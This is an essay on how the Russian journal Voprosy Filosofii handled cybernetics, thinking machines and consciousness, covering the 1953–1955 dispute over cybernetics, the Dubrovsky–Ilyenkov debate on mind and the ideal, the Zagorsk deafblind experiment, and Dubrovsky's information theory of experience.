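# Voprosy Filosofii on artificial intelligence and consciousness

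## The journal and the Soviet dispute over cybernetics, 1947 to the 1960s

*Voprosy Filosofii* (Вопросы философии, "Problems of Philosophy") is the principal Russian philosophy journal. The Soviet Academy of Sciences began publishing it in July 1947, and the Russian Academy of Sciences publishes it today. Andrei Zhdanov, a leading party ideologist, initiated its founding, and the philosopher Bonifaty Kedrov was its first editor. Reference works often call it the successor of *Under the Banner of Marxism*, a Moscow journal that closed in 1944. The present editor, Boris Pruzhinin, disputes this in *On Philosophy, Science and Journal Policy* (2024). He cites the founding documents, which the staff published in 2017, and maintains that the journal was a new one.

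The journal came out three times a year at first, six times a year from 1951 and monthly from 1958. Its print run was about 40,000 copies in 1971 and about 3,000 in 2007, and Pruzhinin gives 1,000 for 2024. He says it peaked in the 1990s, when the journal issued supplements with previously unpublished works by Russian philosophers. Issue no. 4 of 2025 included two articles on artificial intelligence and one on poets and ChatGPT, along with studies of Dostoevsky's novels and of religious worship in medieval Japan.

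Fyodor Konstantinov edited the journal from 1952 to 1954, Mikhail Kammari from 1954 to 1959, and Mark Mitin for most of the 1960s. Ivan Frolov took over in 1968. Vladislav Lektorsky was editor from 1988 until his deputy Pruzhinin succeeded him. This happened in 2008 according to the Russian philosophy journal *Filosofskie nauki* (2015), and in 2009 according to other lists. Pruzhinin was still editor-in-chief in late 2024.

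In its early decades the journal worked within dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, which holds that matter is primary and that mind is a product or reflection of it. It is "dialectical" in holding that matter takes qualitatively different forms (physical, living, social), each with its own laws that do not reduce to those of the form below. The two standard errors for a Soviet author were therefore idealism, which treats mind or ideas as basic, and mechanicism, which accepts that everything is material but explains life and thought as if they were machinery.

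Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, points out that many Soviet scientists drew real inspiration from this philosophy. But the press and the party also used its terms to condemn classical genetics, quantum mechanics and a theory of chemical bonding, so a charge of idealism in a philosophy journal could do practical harm. When two mathematicians offered the journal a defence of cybernetics in the early 1950s, the editors agreed to print it if the Communist Party gave permission. Readers had good reason to take whatever the journal printed on a sensitive subject as a sign of what the party would tolerate.

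Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and published its founding book in 1948. Soviet journalists began to mock it in 1950, and Peters recounts that research libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation. By 1952 the weekly *Literaturnaya gazeta* was calling cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists.

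### "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"

The journal joined in with its fifth issue of 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, when it published *Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?* under the pseudonym "Materialist" (1953). Materialist praises computers at some length, saying that they do arithmetic in thousandths of a second, finish in minutes calculations that take a skilled mathematician a week, and make no mistakes, and that Soviet builders and economists need them. Materialist objects to the theory that Wiener and others had built on them.

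Wiener defined cybernetics as the theory of control and communication in machines and living organisms. Materialist reads this as a plan to prove that the two do not differ in principle, and quotes scientists who seem to confirm it. John Young, of the University of London, had called the brain a giant computing machine with 15 billion cells, while the largest existing machine had 23,000 valves. A more cautious American professor put the best machine on the level of a flatworm's nervous system. Materialist thinks both men mistake a difference in kind for a difference in number.

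Several arguments are meant to show that the difference is one of kind. One is that a computer regulates itself only through connections that people designed, down to the smallest screw, and only as they set it to. This argument is weak, because a mechanism's origin does not determine what it can do.

Another argument draws on the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose theory of reflexes was officially the scientific basis of materialist psychology. Wiener had written that nothing prevents a computing machine from showing conditioned reflexes, or learned responses to a signal. He had in mind a device by the British researcher Grey Walter that started at a whistle, moved towards weak light, backed away from strong light and steered around obstacles. Materialist answers that the device is a mechanism controlled by signals and has nothing in common with human reflexes. Pavlov taught that people have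 a "second signal system", speech, in addition to the signals of the senses, and that it makes abstraction and generalisation possible. But Materialist also describes the brain's activity as strictly determined by outside influences, which is close to what a cyberneticist would have said. Peters adds that Pavlov himself had modelled the reflex on a telephone switchboard.

The argument from consciousness holds up better, and one can take it seriously without accepting anything else in Materialist's article. Materialist cites a 1951 article in which the philosopher John Wisdom admitted that cybernetics leaves out the mental side of action, and so cannot solve the mind-body problem because it drops one of the two things it was supposed to relate. Materialist argues that the cyberneticists discarded consciousness, as the American behaviourists had before them, because nobody could ascribe it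 to a machine. Materialist also cites the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who held that since these machines have no consciousness like ours, nobody may equate their operation with thinking.

Materialist also calls cyberneticists "learned lackeys" of imperialism and claims that capitalists dream of factories without workers, and therefore without strikes, and that cybernetics makes this dream look scientific. Wiener had predicted an industrial revolution after which a person of average ability would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and Materialist writes as if Wiener looked forward to it. Materialist also turns an American admiral's remark that machines might one day help to analyse international relations into a plan to seat robots at peace talks. None of this bears on whether a brain is like a computer. Only one sentence, near the end, gives the philosophical verdict that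 cybernetics extends the principles of computing machines to nature and society without regard for their qualitative differences, and is therefore mechanicism turning into idealism.

### "The Main Features of Cybernetics"

The reply came two years later, in the fourth issue of 1955, after long preparation. According to Peters, Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in 1952 in the secret library of a military design bureau and passed his enthusiasm on to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. The two recruited Sergei Sobolev, an academician and deputy director of the institute that worked on the atomic bomb. Peters dates Kitov and Lyapunov's visit to the journal's editors to "sometime in 1952". If that is right, the editors had already been offered a defence when they printed the attack. Party officials listened to the two men, agreed that the attitude to cybernetics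 had to change, and told them to give public lectures first. Kitov spoke for cybernetics at the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954. Shilov and Kitov (2021), in the memorial volume *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*, call the occasion famous.

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov (1955), in *The Main Features of Cybernetics*, thank the audiences of those lectures in their opening note. (A Czech mathematics journal carried their article and Kolman's in free translation in 1956.) They divide cybernetics into three areas:

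1. information theory, which treats the processing and transmission of messages statistically;
2. the theory of self-organising logical processes in computers, which resemble processes of human thought;
3. the theory of automatic control, above all of feedback, including the study of the nervous system and sense organs from the standpoint of what they do.

The concept of information connects the three. The authors define information as a report of any event that was not known beforehand, always one of a range of possible reports. They count as information the effect of the environment on an organism, what a pupil learns at school, and the data in a computer. Its effect does not depend on the energy that carries it, since a telephone call can stop a factory. Control, in general, means using small masses and energies that carry information to steer large ones. A regulator sends signals to the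 object it controls, the object sends back signals about its actual state, and the regulator turns these into new commands. The authors find the same closed loop in a machine tool and in an arm, where the muscles send signals back to the brain.

They also give the mathematics. If a source can send n equally likely messages, each carries log₂ n units of information, so the answer to an even yes-or-no question carries exactly one. Where the messages have unequal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average is

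H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

which the American engineer Claude Shannon had called entropy. H is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and for two independent sources it adds up. The authors compare the concept with that of energy, which had let physicists dispense with phlogiston and caloric and look at nature from a single point of view. For a Soviet reader the comparison had a further use, because it placed information among the respectable quantities of physics.

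They are impressed that the computer can change the course of a calculation according to intermediate results. They are also impressed that it stores its program in the same memory as its numbers, so it can operate on the program too and work out further steps from a few general principles. The computer does all of this through a long chain of yes-or-no choices in relays. They argue that a nerve cell behaves much like a relay because it is either at rest or excited. It fires when enough signals from its neighbours arrive within a very short time to pass a threshold, and it cannot fire again until it has briefly recovered.

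This lets them answer the argument from Pavlov in Pavlov's own terms. A programmer can make a machine respond to a signal more reliably the more often the signal comes, and "forget" the response if the signal stops coming. This is at least similar to a conditioned reflex. They even call the machine's codes and commands a very primitive analogue of the second signal system.

But they set firm limits on what machines can do. They argue that a machine can no more replace the brain than an excavator can replace the hand, and that the brain keeps working when some of its cells fail, whereas the loss of one component can stop a computer. They also say that a machine will never do creative work of its own. The point about reliability reflects the hardware of 1955. They give no argument for the claim about creativity, and it is hard to tell how far they believed it and how far they included it to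 get the paper published.

Sobolev and colleagues answer the political charges bluntly. They write that some Soviet philosophers made a serious mistake by rejecting cybernetics wholesale without finding out what it was, relying instead on sensational Western journalism. Talk of pseudoscience, they say, often hides ignorance, and modelling the nervous system with electronic devices is a deeply materialist idea. They add that Wiener had warned that the new machines would bring people misery under capitalism, and had looked for a remedy in a society that values human life for itself and not as something to buy and sell. He had also doubted that mathematics could do much for the study of society. Materialist had quoted those doubts as proof that Wiener did not believe in objective social laws, while accusing cyberneticists in the same pages of forcing their theory on society. The two accusations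 are hard to reconcile, and the mathematicians clearly have the stronger argument on this point.

### Kolman on analogy

The mathematicians had shown that the comparison between brain and machine was useful. In the article directly after theirs, the philosopher Ernest Kolman addressed whether a Marxist was entitled to use it. Kolman was an odd ally. Peters describes him as a loyal Bolshevik who had hounded unorthodox mathematicians and defended Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics, though he had also spent time in a labour camp after the war for straying from the party line. Readers could tell from his support that the new position was politically safe.

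Kolman's *What Is Cybernetics?* (1955) names the 1953 article in its first sentence. Kolman grants that the article was right to criticise the American publicity for cybernetics and the attempts to replace psychology and social science with it, but says it ignored everything of value in the field. The French Marxist André Lentin, whom Materialist had cited with approval, had called cybernetics a weapon of the Cold War against Pavlov. Kolman replies that the enemy would hardly build institutes and hold congresses merely to discredit Pavlov, since it had cheaper means of propaganda. He also disputes Materialist's use of de Broglie, who had criticised the excesses of cybernetics but had also chaired a conference on it and set out its merits.

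Kolman's main step is to redefine cybernetics as the study of processes that differ in nature but share a quantitative form, and so can be treated together. Physics already had an example in the theory of oscillations, where the same equations cover a pendulum, a sound wave and an electric circuit, though no one supposes that these are the same thing. Information theory also works this way. A reader can find a picture in a 1,024-page book in ten steps by repeatedly halving the pages left to search, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and the number of steps is the same whatever the picture shows.

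Kolman argues that an analogy is legitimate as long as it rests on real internal relations and nobody mistakes it for identity. James Clerk Maxwell learned a great deal by treating the electromagnetic field as if it were an incompressible fluid, without ever believing that electricity is a fluid. For the brain and the computer, the internal relation is the law that living tissue responds to a stimulus fully or not at all, like a switch. Kolman also turns the ideological charge against his opponents, suggesting that people who deny every analogy between living and non-living processes are often hiding a belief in a special life force, which is incompatible with materialism.

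Two of Kolman's examples show where he puts the boundary. A British firm was hiring out an electronic "mouse" that took 120 seconds to blunder through a maze of 25 cells on its first run and 15 seconds to get through on its second. In its brochure, the firm claimed that the mouse had formed a conditioned reflex and had a memory. Kolman finds this ridiculous. He accepts only that lasting electromagnetic connections had formed in the machine and that it therefore stopped making useless movements. His other example is the curve that shows how people forget a list of fifty random syllables. Theorists could derive such a curve as well as measure it, so mathematics can partly describe memory. But Kolman thinks information theory gives only a first approximation, because people make logical links even between nonsense syllables and their memory changes with time, while a machine's store must stay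 the same.

Kolman is as cautious about thinking machines as the writers published alongside him. He quotes Wiener's remark that whether a machine thinks is only a matter of definition, and dismisses it as pragmatism. He also argues mathematically that machines cannot wholly replace mathematicians. Soviet logicians had proved that some classes of problem have no single algorithm, so each case needs its own solution. This would count against machines only if mathematicians could solve every case, and Kolman gives no reason to think they can. He ends more boldly, saying that technology had so far extended the human hand and was now beginning to extend the brain. He supports this with a line from Karl Marx's notebooks describing machines as organs of the human brain made by the human hand.

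Neither article of 1955 directly answers the objection from consciousness. Both show that a machine can do some of what a nervous system does and deny that the two are identical, but neither discusses what the difference has to do with experience.

### Did philosophers persecute cybernetics?

The usual account is that Soviet philosophers and journalists attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience until Stalin's death, and that mathematicians and engineers then rescued it. Peters takes this outline from the historian Slava Gerovitch and broadly follows it, but he presents the attacks as milder. He knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part. The attacks were untidy, more anti-American than anti-cybernetic, and far from the most vicious of the period. One Soviet specialist later recalled that the critics wrote with indifference and even fatigue.

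Krushanov (2021), of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, goes further in *Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR* and argues that philosophers have nothing to apologise for. He reasons that a disciplined party apparatus could not have launched a national campaign in 1953 without an order, and that nobody could give one while Stalin's heirs were fighting for power after his death. He thinks it very likely that the Materialist article was the idea of Konstantinov, a new editor who needed to mark his arrival, and he sees no visible consequences from it. The best-known attack, the entry in the 1954 *Concise Philosophical Dictionary* that called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience", may not have been written by a philosopher. A 2016 book by V. D. Pikhorovich reports that a deputy of the computer designer Sergei Lebedev wrote it.

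The evidence for this is thin. Pikhorovich heard the story about the dictionary from an anonymous source and does not vouch for it. The argument from Stalin's death cannot explain the attacks of 1950 to 1952. If Konstantinov did commission the Materialist article, the editor of the country's leading philosophy journal was behind it, so philosophers would still bear some of the blame. Shilov and Kitov reprint eight anti-cybernetic texts, two of them by the philosopher Bernard Bykhovsky. In 1955 Sobolev and his co-authors had no doubt that philosophers were to blame.

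Still, Krushanov is right that "persecution" is a strong word for a series of hostile articles, some of them by journalists, when the same journal printed the rebuttal within two years. The loss of access to Wiener's book probably did more harm.

### The 1960s

The official attitude changed quickly after 1955. In 1959 the Academy set up a Scientific Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and engineer, and a Russian translation of Wiener's book was in print by then. The council had a philosophical section by 1962. Krushanov credits Soviet philosophers with substantial work in the years that followed, naming Arkady Ursul on the nature of information and A. V. Bokarev and L. A. Petrushenko on control. In his view Western philosophers produced nothing comparable, because cybernetics in the West soon split into computer science, robotics, artificial intelligence and other fields,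 while in the Soviet Union it remained a single field long enough for philosophers to develop a philosophy of it.

He names no article on thinking machines from *Voprosy Filosofii* in that decade, so it remains unclear how far the journal itself took the question beyond the cautious answers of 1955. In 1968 it did publish an article by David Dubrovsky on mind and brain, which set off a dispute with Evald Ilyenkov.

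## The dispute between Dubrovsky and Ilyenkov over mind and brain, 1968 to 1979

The psychophysiological problem is the Russian name for the question of how mental phenomena relate to processes in the brain. By the 1960s some Soviet Marxists had decided that it was not a real problem. Felix Mikhailov called it a pseudo-problem that only a crude materialist could raise. Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), a Hegelian Marxist, held that nobody could infer a person's psychology from the anatomy of the body. David Dubrovsky (born 1929) rejected both views in his article *Brain and Psyche*, published in *Voprosy Filosofii* no. 8 of 1968.

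### The exchange of 1968

Ivanov (2019), in *The Mind-Body Problem and the Problem of the Ideal*, published in the journal *Psikhologicheskie issledovaniya*, quotes the main passages on both sides. Mikhailov had argued that the problem presupposes vulgar materialism, the view that a sensation or a thought is simply a bodily process. Dubrovsky turned this round:

1. For a consistent vulgar materialist, the mental is identical with the physiological.
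2. If the two are identical, there is no relation between them left to explain.
3. The problem arises only for people who think that mental phenomena have special features, subjectivity and ideality, and who also think that the brain produces them.

So the problem arises for opponents of vulgar materialism, which Soviet philosophers considered themselves to be. This argument works against Mikhailov, and Ivanov accepts it. It does not apply to Ilyenkov, who set the problem aside for a different reason.

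Ilyenkov reasoned that psychological characteristics exist in a wider system than the brain: the relations between people, which are mediated by the things they make for one another. As evidence, he said that Aristotle's brain did not differ anatomically in any essential way from that of Democritus, nor Raphael's eyes from Goya's, yet they produced opposite concepts and images. He inferred that these differences must come from something other than the organs.

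Dubrovsky disputed the premise that the two brains were the same. He argued that every brain has anatomical peculiarities, which can be considerable in its microstructure. But he held that genes play an essential, not a decisive, part in forming a personality, and that the specifically human activity of the brain is as much a social product as the mind is.

Ilyenkov replied in no. 11 with *Psyche and Brain*. He granted that brains vary but argued that this does not matter, because nervous systems of different types are equally capable of the specifically human functions. Under a microscope, he wrote, they show variations within one norm, and a sensible neurologist would see no reason to intervene. He also claimed that social activity determines all the specifically human functions of the brain, and the structures behind them, "100%". Dubrovsky had reasoned that people share roughly the same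 social environment, so the differences between them must have a physiological source. Ilyenkov suggested that people might instead be roughly the same, and that their environments, which are always particular and historical, differ.

Dubrovsky answered in no. 3 of 1969 that this claim was extreme and lacked a strict argument, and that the discussion of the main question had unfortunately not taken place. Ivanov mostly agrees, though he finds Dubrovsky's own position underdeveloped too and thinks the two men's arguments are about equally strong.

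One problem with the 100% claim is that it covers two questions. The first is why human beings can speak and reason at all, and plausibly nobody would do so without other people. The second is why individuals differ in what they do with these abilities, and Ilyenkov had little to offer on that. Dubrovsky (2023), in *To the 50th Anniversary of Debates with E.V. Ilyenkov*, published in *Semioticheskie issledovaniya*, recalls that studies already existed of identical twins who had grown up apart from birth and were strikingly alike. He adds that most participants in the journal's 1969 discussion took his side.

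Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that different materials could realise it, and Ivanov credits this idea with making the project of artificial intelligence possible. He notices that Ilyenkov, who was not a functionalist, gave a functionalist answer about the microscope, while Dubrovsky, who often described his own theory as a kind of functionalism, appealed to physical detail. Ivanov does not ask whether something other than a brain could do the brain's work. Ilyenkov's later article suggests that he would have disliked the question.

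### Money and the ideal

By the time Ilyenkov returned to the subject, the argument had shifted to the ideal, a term for the way thoughts, meanings and values exist. He wrote his essay in 1975 for a collective volume that Lektorsky's department at the Institute of Philosophy was preparing. According to Ivanov, ideological pressure from the institute's leadership prevented the volume from being published. *Voprosy Filosofii* printed the essay in nos. 6 and 7 of 1979, after Ilyenkov's death.

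Ilyenkov's main target was a definition from Dubrovsky's book *Mental Phenomena and the Brain* (1971), published under the Academy's council on cybernetics. Dubrovsky defined the ideal as information present to a person, a "strictly personal phenomenon" that a certain type of brain process realises. He gave his reasoning most clearly in a later book, *The Problem of the Ideal* (1983). He argued that the material is objective reality and the ideal is its opposite, so the ideal can only be subjective reality, his term for conscious experience as it is given to the person who has it. On this view, nothing ideal exists outside the consciousness of individuals.

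Ilyenkov (1979), in *The Problem of the Ideal*, first argues that although consciousness is ideal, it does not follow that everything ideal is consciousness, just as bread is food but not all food is bread. If everything outside consciousness were material, unconscious motives would be material too, and Sigmund Freud would have to count as a materialist. Dubrovsky had also said that his definition of the ideal covered false thoughts as well as true ones. Ilyenkov thought this showed what was wrong with the definition, because philosophers since Plato had needed the category to separate a person's passing mental states from things like mathematical truths, grammar, and moral and legal rules. These bind every individual, and a child has to learn them as something already there.

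But how can anything be ideal and not be in someone's head? Ilyenkov's best example is the form of value, which he takes from Marx's *Capital*. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Any useful object can take on value, and iron bars, gold coins, paper notes and promissory notes can all express it.
2. Value has no body of its own. No physical or chemical test would find it in these objects, and it passes from one to another and can even grow on the way.
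3. Value is nonetheless real, since it governs the movement of goods and people regardless of what any one of them thinks or wants.

So value is ideal, and it exists outside people's heads, in the commodities themselves, without being a material property of them. Someone who privately decides that banknotes are worthless can still spend them.

As a materialist, Ilyenkov cannot treat value as independent of material things, so he defines the ideal as a relation between them in which one thing, while remaining itself, represents the general nature of another. In the second instalment he identifies what is represented in the case of value as a form of people's joint activity, fixed in a thing.

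He uses the same idea against Immanuel Kant, who had contrasted a hundred real thalers in the pocket with a hundred imagined ones. The young Marx had replied that if a man takes paper money to a country where people do not know this use of paper, everyone will laugh at his "subjective" idea. The thalers in the pocket were also a shared social representation, which Kant had mistaken for a plain physical fact.

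Ilyenkov agrees that nothing ideal would exist without people and their brains. But he argues that relations of production would not exist without them either, and no Marxist placed those in the cortex. A person thinks with the brain as a person works with the hand, and the product of the work is not inside the hand. In his example, a mathematician who studies a sphere is not studying his own neurons, and he finds properties in the sphere that nobody consciously put there.

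The argument shows that value is not one person's private state, but it shows less clearly that value is more than the combined habits and expectations of many people. Ilyenkov answers that social consciousness is not individual consciousness repeated many times, just as a Gothic cathedral does not have the shape of a brick. But a cathedral is still made of bricks, so the comparison also supports Dubrovsky's position.

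### Codes, machines and cats

Ilyenkov deals with cybernetics in a few scornful paragraphs. Marx had written that the ideal is the material "transplanted" into the human head and transformed there. Ilyenkov argues that if readers take "head" to mean the brain, the transplanting becomes a physiological process, and people start to describe the ideal as a code and thinking as the conversion of some signals into others. Electrical equipment also converts signals, so this definition would cover countless events inside machines and, in the end, any case of one physical system acting on another, and the word "ideal" would no longer distinguish anything.

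He compares this to the use of the word "labour" in bourgeois economics. Once economists applied it to a donkey pulling a cart and the wind turning a mill, he says, the sun and the wind also counted as producers of value. In his view, codes and neurodynamic models describe at best the material preconditions of the ideal. He agrees that highly developed animals have a psyche, but holds that even they lack the ideal.

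Ilyenkov argues that an individual caught up in a network of social relations does the thinking, whereas "physiologists and cyberneticists" attribute it to the brain. A device that merely processes signals therefore does not think, however complicated it is, because it lacks a life among people and their things. *Voprosy Filosofii* had given a different reason in 1953, which was that people had designed the machine.

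Dubrovsky started from a much more favorable view of cybernetics. In a chapter of his 1971 book on the physiological interpretation of mental phenomena, he credits it with revolutionizing all of natural science and makes the concept of information central to explaining how subjective phenomena relate to the brain. Ilyenkov's followers criticized him for this. In 2007, I. A. Plekhanov linked the later popularity of Dubrovsky's theory to the idea that man is a cybernetic being, in an article in the bulletin of Nizhny Novgorod University. Dubrovsky attributes this criticism to emotion.

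In his 1983 book, Dubrovsky argued that Ilyenkov's definition of the ideal was too broad, the same objection Ilyenkov had made to his. Ilyenkov had defined the ideal as something material that remains itself while representing something else. Dubrovsky replied that this definition would include the nerve impulses that travel from a cat's retina to its brain when it watches a mouse, and a bell that "represents" food to a trained dog. He also objected that if the ideal is objective, nothing separates it from the material, and that a fleeting thought or a sense impression, which Ilyenkov had refused to call ideal, must then be material.

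This last objection is hard for Ilyenkov to answer. Near the start of his essay he writes that consciousness is ideal and in no respect material. But towards the end of the first instalment he calls it senseless to apply "ideality" to a person's purely individual mental states, such as a feeling of heaviness in the stomach. He does not say what such states are if they are not ideal.

Ilyenkov could no longer reply, so Ivanov uses analytic philosophy of mind to construct an answer for him. Ilyenkov repeatedly calls the forms of culture "norms", and Ivanov thinks this normativity separates the ideal from the material. Material things, including the cat's retina, stand in causal relations, while ideal forms are things that people can follow or violate, and can cite as reasons. If a man who has shot someone tells the court that he took the victim for a criminal, the court will consider that.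 It will not accept an account of how light on his retina activated his motor cortex and contracted his finger, even if the account is correct, because it leaves out what the man was responsible for.

Here Ivanov follows the philosopher John McDowell, whose *Mind and World* (1994) treats the relation between mind and world as normative. David Bakhurst, a Canadian philosopher who has long written about Ilyenkov, had already drawn the parallel with McDowell in *Voprosy Filosofii* in 1999. Ivanov also finds Ilyenkov's view close to the "extended mind" thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who count some objects outside the head as parts of a cognitive process, though he thinks Ilyenkov gave society a larger role than they do.

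Ivanov concludes that the mind-body problem is a pseudo-problem for anyone who wants to understand the content of concepts, since a causal explanation will always leave out the norms. This limited claim seems right. He also recommends giving up the notion of subjective reality and keeping only the idea that each person perceives the world from a particular perspective, but this does not follow. Dubrovsky wanted to know how a brain process can be accompanied by an experience at all, and an account of the norms governing the word "pain" does not answer that question.

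The dispute also had a political side. *Philosophy of Consciousness and the Awareness of Philosophy in the Interior of the Soviet Era* (Klimova 2020, in *Filosofskie nauki*) examines the Soviet debates on consciousness in terms of freedom and unfreedom. Dubrovsky says he wanted to rehabilitate individual consciousness as a subject for philosophy, at a time when the state was policing it in the name of social consciousness. The institute that refused to publish Ilyenkov's essay evidently did not consider him a safe author either.

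### The Zagorsk experiment

Ilyenkov believed that work with deafblind children at a home in Zagorsk, a town near Moscow, had confirmed his theory. The home opened in 1963 and was headed by Alexander Meshcheryakov. *The Meshcheryakov Experiment* (Bakhurst and Padden, 1991) describes him as one of the successors of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Ilyenkov joined the work in 1967. Four of the home's pupils, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalia Korneeva, Alexander Suvorov and Yuri Lerner, completed psychology degrees at Moscow State University in 1977. People now call this work the Zagorsk experiment, although Suvorov says in *Lessons of the Zagorsk Experiment in the Context of Deafblind Psychology* (2015) that he had written about it all his life without using the phrase.

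In *Nurture and Nature*, a defence of Ilyenkov in *Filosofskaya antropologiya*, Maidansky (2019) explains the method, which goes back to Ivan Sokolyansky's laboratory in Kharkov in the 1920s. The teacher holds the child's hand and guides it through an action, such as eating soup with a spoon. The teacher eases off at the slightest sign that the child is doing part of it alone, until the child can do the whole action. If a child does not search for anything at all, the teacher first moves food a little away, so that the child has to follow the smell, and later puts obstacles in between. Ilyenkov thought that a mental image first arises in such movement around things, and that language comes afterwards. In an unpublished piece on a three-year-old called Rita, he replaced "the Word" with "the spoon" in the opening of St John's Gospel.

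In 1977 Ilyenkov reported on the results in *Kommunist*, the journal of the party's Central Committee. He argued, roughly, that a deafblind child starts with a few organic needs and no psyche, that teachers supply everything else through joint activity, and that some of these children have reached university level. He concluded that society makes the human personality from zero, and that heredity contributes nothing specifically human to it.

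Dubrovsky, who is a party to the dispute, calls this a falsification. By his account, a teacher of the four students approached him and helped him see the records of the Institute of Defectology, the Soviet centre for research on disabled children. All four had learned to speak before they became deafblind, and Lerner had finished the third year of an ordinary school and came to Zagorsk at 17. Two of them had some hearing left and the other two some sight. Suvorov travelled around Moscow alone. Dubrovsky began to say this in lectures, and in 1980 *Kommunist* printed an attack accusing him of openly revising Marxism. He says it nearly cost him his post.

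He is not the only witness. Sirotkin and the researcher E. K. Shakenova gave the main paper at a 1988 conference that he helped to organise, and the director of the Institute of Defectology endorsed it. Sirotkin said there that Ilyenkov had knowingly concealed facts for the sake of the theory. He and Shakenova also described threats against the students over a book in which they told their life stories.

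Yuri Pushchaev examined the case in two articles in *Voprosy Filosofii* in 2013. He accepts that the official story did not match the facts but calls it an error, not a fraud. Meshcheryakov had printed the students' histories in a book, where a persistent reader could find them. Ilyenkov and his colleagues also believed that losing sight and hearing early in life was equivalent to being born deafblind, and they badly wanted their theory to be true. Dubrovsky replies that the loss did not come early, and that Ilyenkov knew this.

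In the passages Dubrovsky quotes from the *Kommunist* article, Ilyenkov names the four but does not say "from birth". But in a November 1977 newspaper interview, he said that they had once had neither psyche nor self-awareness. He can hardly have believed this of a boy who had been through three years of school. Pushchaev's explanation may account for the theory but not for this statement.

Maidansky defends the theory itself. He says that Ilyenkov used "no psyche" to mean that a child cannot find its way around or look for what it needs, and that every newborn starts at zero in this sense. He says the dispute was about whether personality originates in genes or in relations between people, not about whether genes influence a person's life. Since nobody inherits the ability to use a spoon, he sees no reason to believe that mathematical talent is inherited. He blames journalists for stirring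 up the conflict among the participants and complains that Dubrovsky turned a scientific question into a moral one. Pushchaev answered him in *Voprosy Filosofii* with *Again about the Unlearned Lessons of the Zagorsk Experiment* (2019). Maidansky's *Thinking and Language in Ilyenkov's Logic* (2019), published in the same journal, restated the principle that thought and language both grow out of practical activity.

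The four students had acquired speech in the ordinary way, so they are not the evidence for Ilyenkov's theory that he took them to be, though their histories do not refute it if every newborn starts at zero. Even four students who had been deafblind from birth would have shown only that a human child needs other people to develop a mind, which Dubrovsky never denied. They would not have proved the 100%, because they would still have had human genes. The spoon also proves little, because people can inherit the capacity to learn a skill quickly without inheriting the skill.

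### Two later attempts to settle it

Bakhurst took Ilyenkov's side in two more articles in *Voprosy Filosofii*, in 2010 and 2013. He rejects "cerebralism", the view that mental characteristics belong to the brain, in favour of "personalism", the view that they belong only to the person. On this view, a person's thoughts are wherever the person is. Dubrovsky answers that when Bakhurst sees a familiar woman's face, the image lasts only as long as a particular system in his brain is working, and he sees no reason not to ascribe the image to the brain as much as to the person. The two claims are compatible, because a brain process may sustain the image while it is still the person who recognises the woman and may be wrong about who she is.

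In *The Dialectics of the Ideal in the Concepts of Ilyenkov and Dubrovsky* (*Manuskript*, 2026), Bolshakov tries to combine the two theories. He treats Ilyenkov as describing the social content of the mind and Dubrovsky as describing the individual, neural form in which that content exists. He thinks Ilyenkov was wrong about the facts of Zagorsk but right about the importance of activity. He calls the result "cognitive sovereignty", a person's capacity to choose reflectively and set their own goals, and recommends it for Russian schools and for national security. He mentions artificial intelligence in his introduction, alongside genetic engineering, as a reason the dispute matters again.

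The division of labour is sensible, but it favours Dubrovsky. He had said in 1968 that the mind is a social product with a biological basis, so he can accept most of the synthesis, whereas Ilyenkov would have to give up his claim that the mind is 100% social.

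## Information, experience and artificial minds, 1970s to 2010s

Apart from his quarrel with Ilyenkov, Dubrovsky's main project was a theory of how an experience relates to the brain process behind it. In this theory, which he calls the information approach, he holds that conscious experience is information and that a brain process carries it as a code. In *Consciousness and the Brain*, a retrospective that *Filosofskie nauki* printed in 2024, he dates the idea to the early 1960s and says he first presented it in several articles, three of them in *Voprosy Filosofii* (1966, 1968 and 1969).

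### From a weather forecast to an experience

He explains the theory most plainly in *Subjective Reality and the Brain*, an essay from about 2010 on a book by the Moscow philosopher Vadim Vasilyev. He asks the reader to accept two premises and one convention:

1. Information always has a physical carrier and does not exist apart from it.
2. The same information can have carriers with quite different physical properties.
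3. An experience, such as seeing an object, may count as information about that object.

Dubrovsky illustrates the second premise with the news that a thunderstorm is coming tomorrow, which people can pass on in different languages, in speech, in writing or in Morse code. Suppose a woman hears it from a neighbour, reads it in a newspaper or finds it stored on her phone. Sound waves, ink and electric charge differ in mass, energy and extent, but she learns the same thing and takes an umbrella. She does the same whether the neighbour whispers or shouts. If he speaks a language she does not know, she hears the sounds but does not learn about the storm, so she does not take an umbrella.

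He calls the third item an agreement and challenges anyone who rejects it to give reasons. He uses "information" in Wiener's sense, the content of a message or signal, and leaves its deeper nature open.

Let A be the woman's experience of the news. If A is information, it has a carrier, X, which according to neuroscience is a complex pattern of brain activity. X is the code of A. A and X occur at the same time, have the same cause and correspond one to one. No law of physics requires this X to go with this A. The code formed during the evolution of the species or the life of the individual, and it could have been different. Dubrovsky compares it to the genetic code, which Francis Crick thought was largely a historical accident. In the same way, the experience of red does not have to resemble its cause in the object, as long as it reliably stands for that cause.

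Dubrovsky argues that information in a brain feels like something because a person receives it in "pure" form. The woman is aware of the storm but not of her neurons, and she can do what she likes with the thought, such as imagine getting wet. He thinks this takes at least two stages of coding. The brain first holds the information "in the dark", then recodes it so that the self can use it, which gives information about information. An animal that can do this can try out an action without performing it, so Dubrovsky calls subjective reality the original form of virtual reality.

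The umbrella also illustrates what Dubrovsky calls information causation. Her action depends on the content of the message and on a code she already knows, while the physical properties of the carrier can vary. Sobolev and his colleagues had made a similar point in 1955. Dubrovsky accepts that physical laws hold at every link in the chain but denies that they suffice to explain the result, just as they do not explain an economic crisis or why a friend granted his request.

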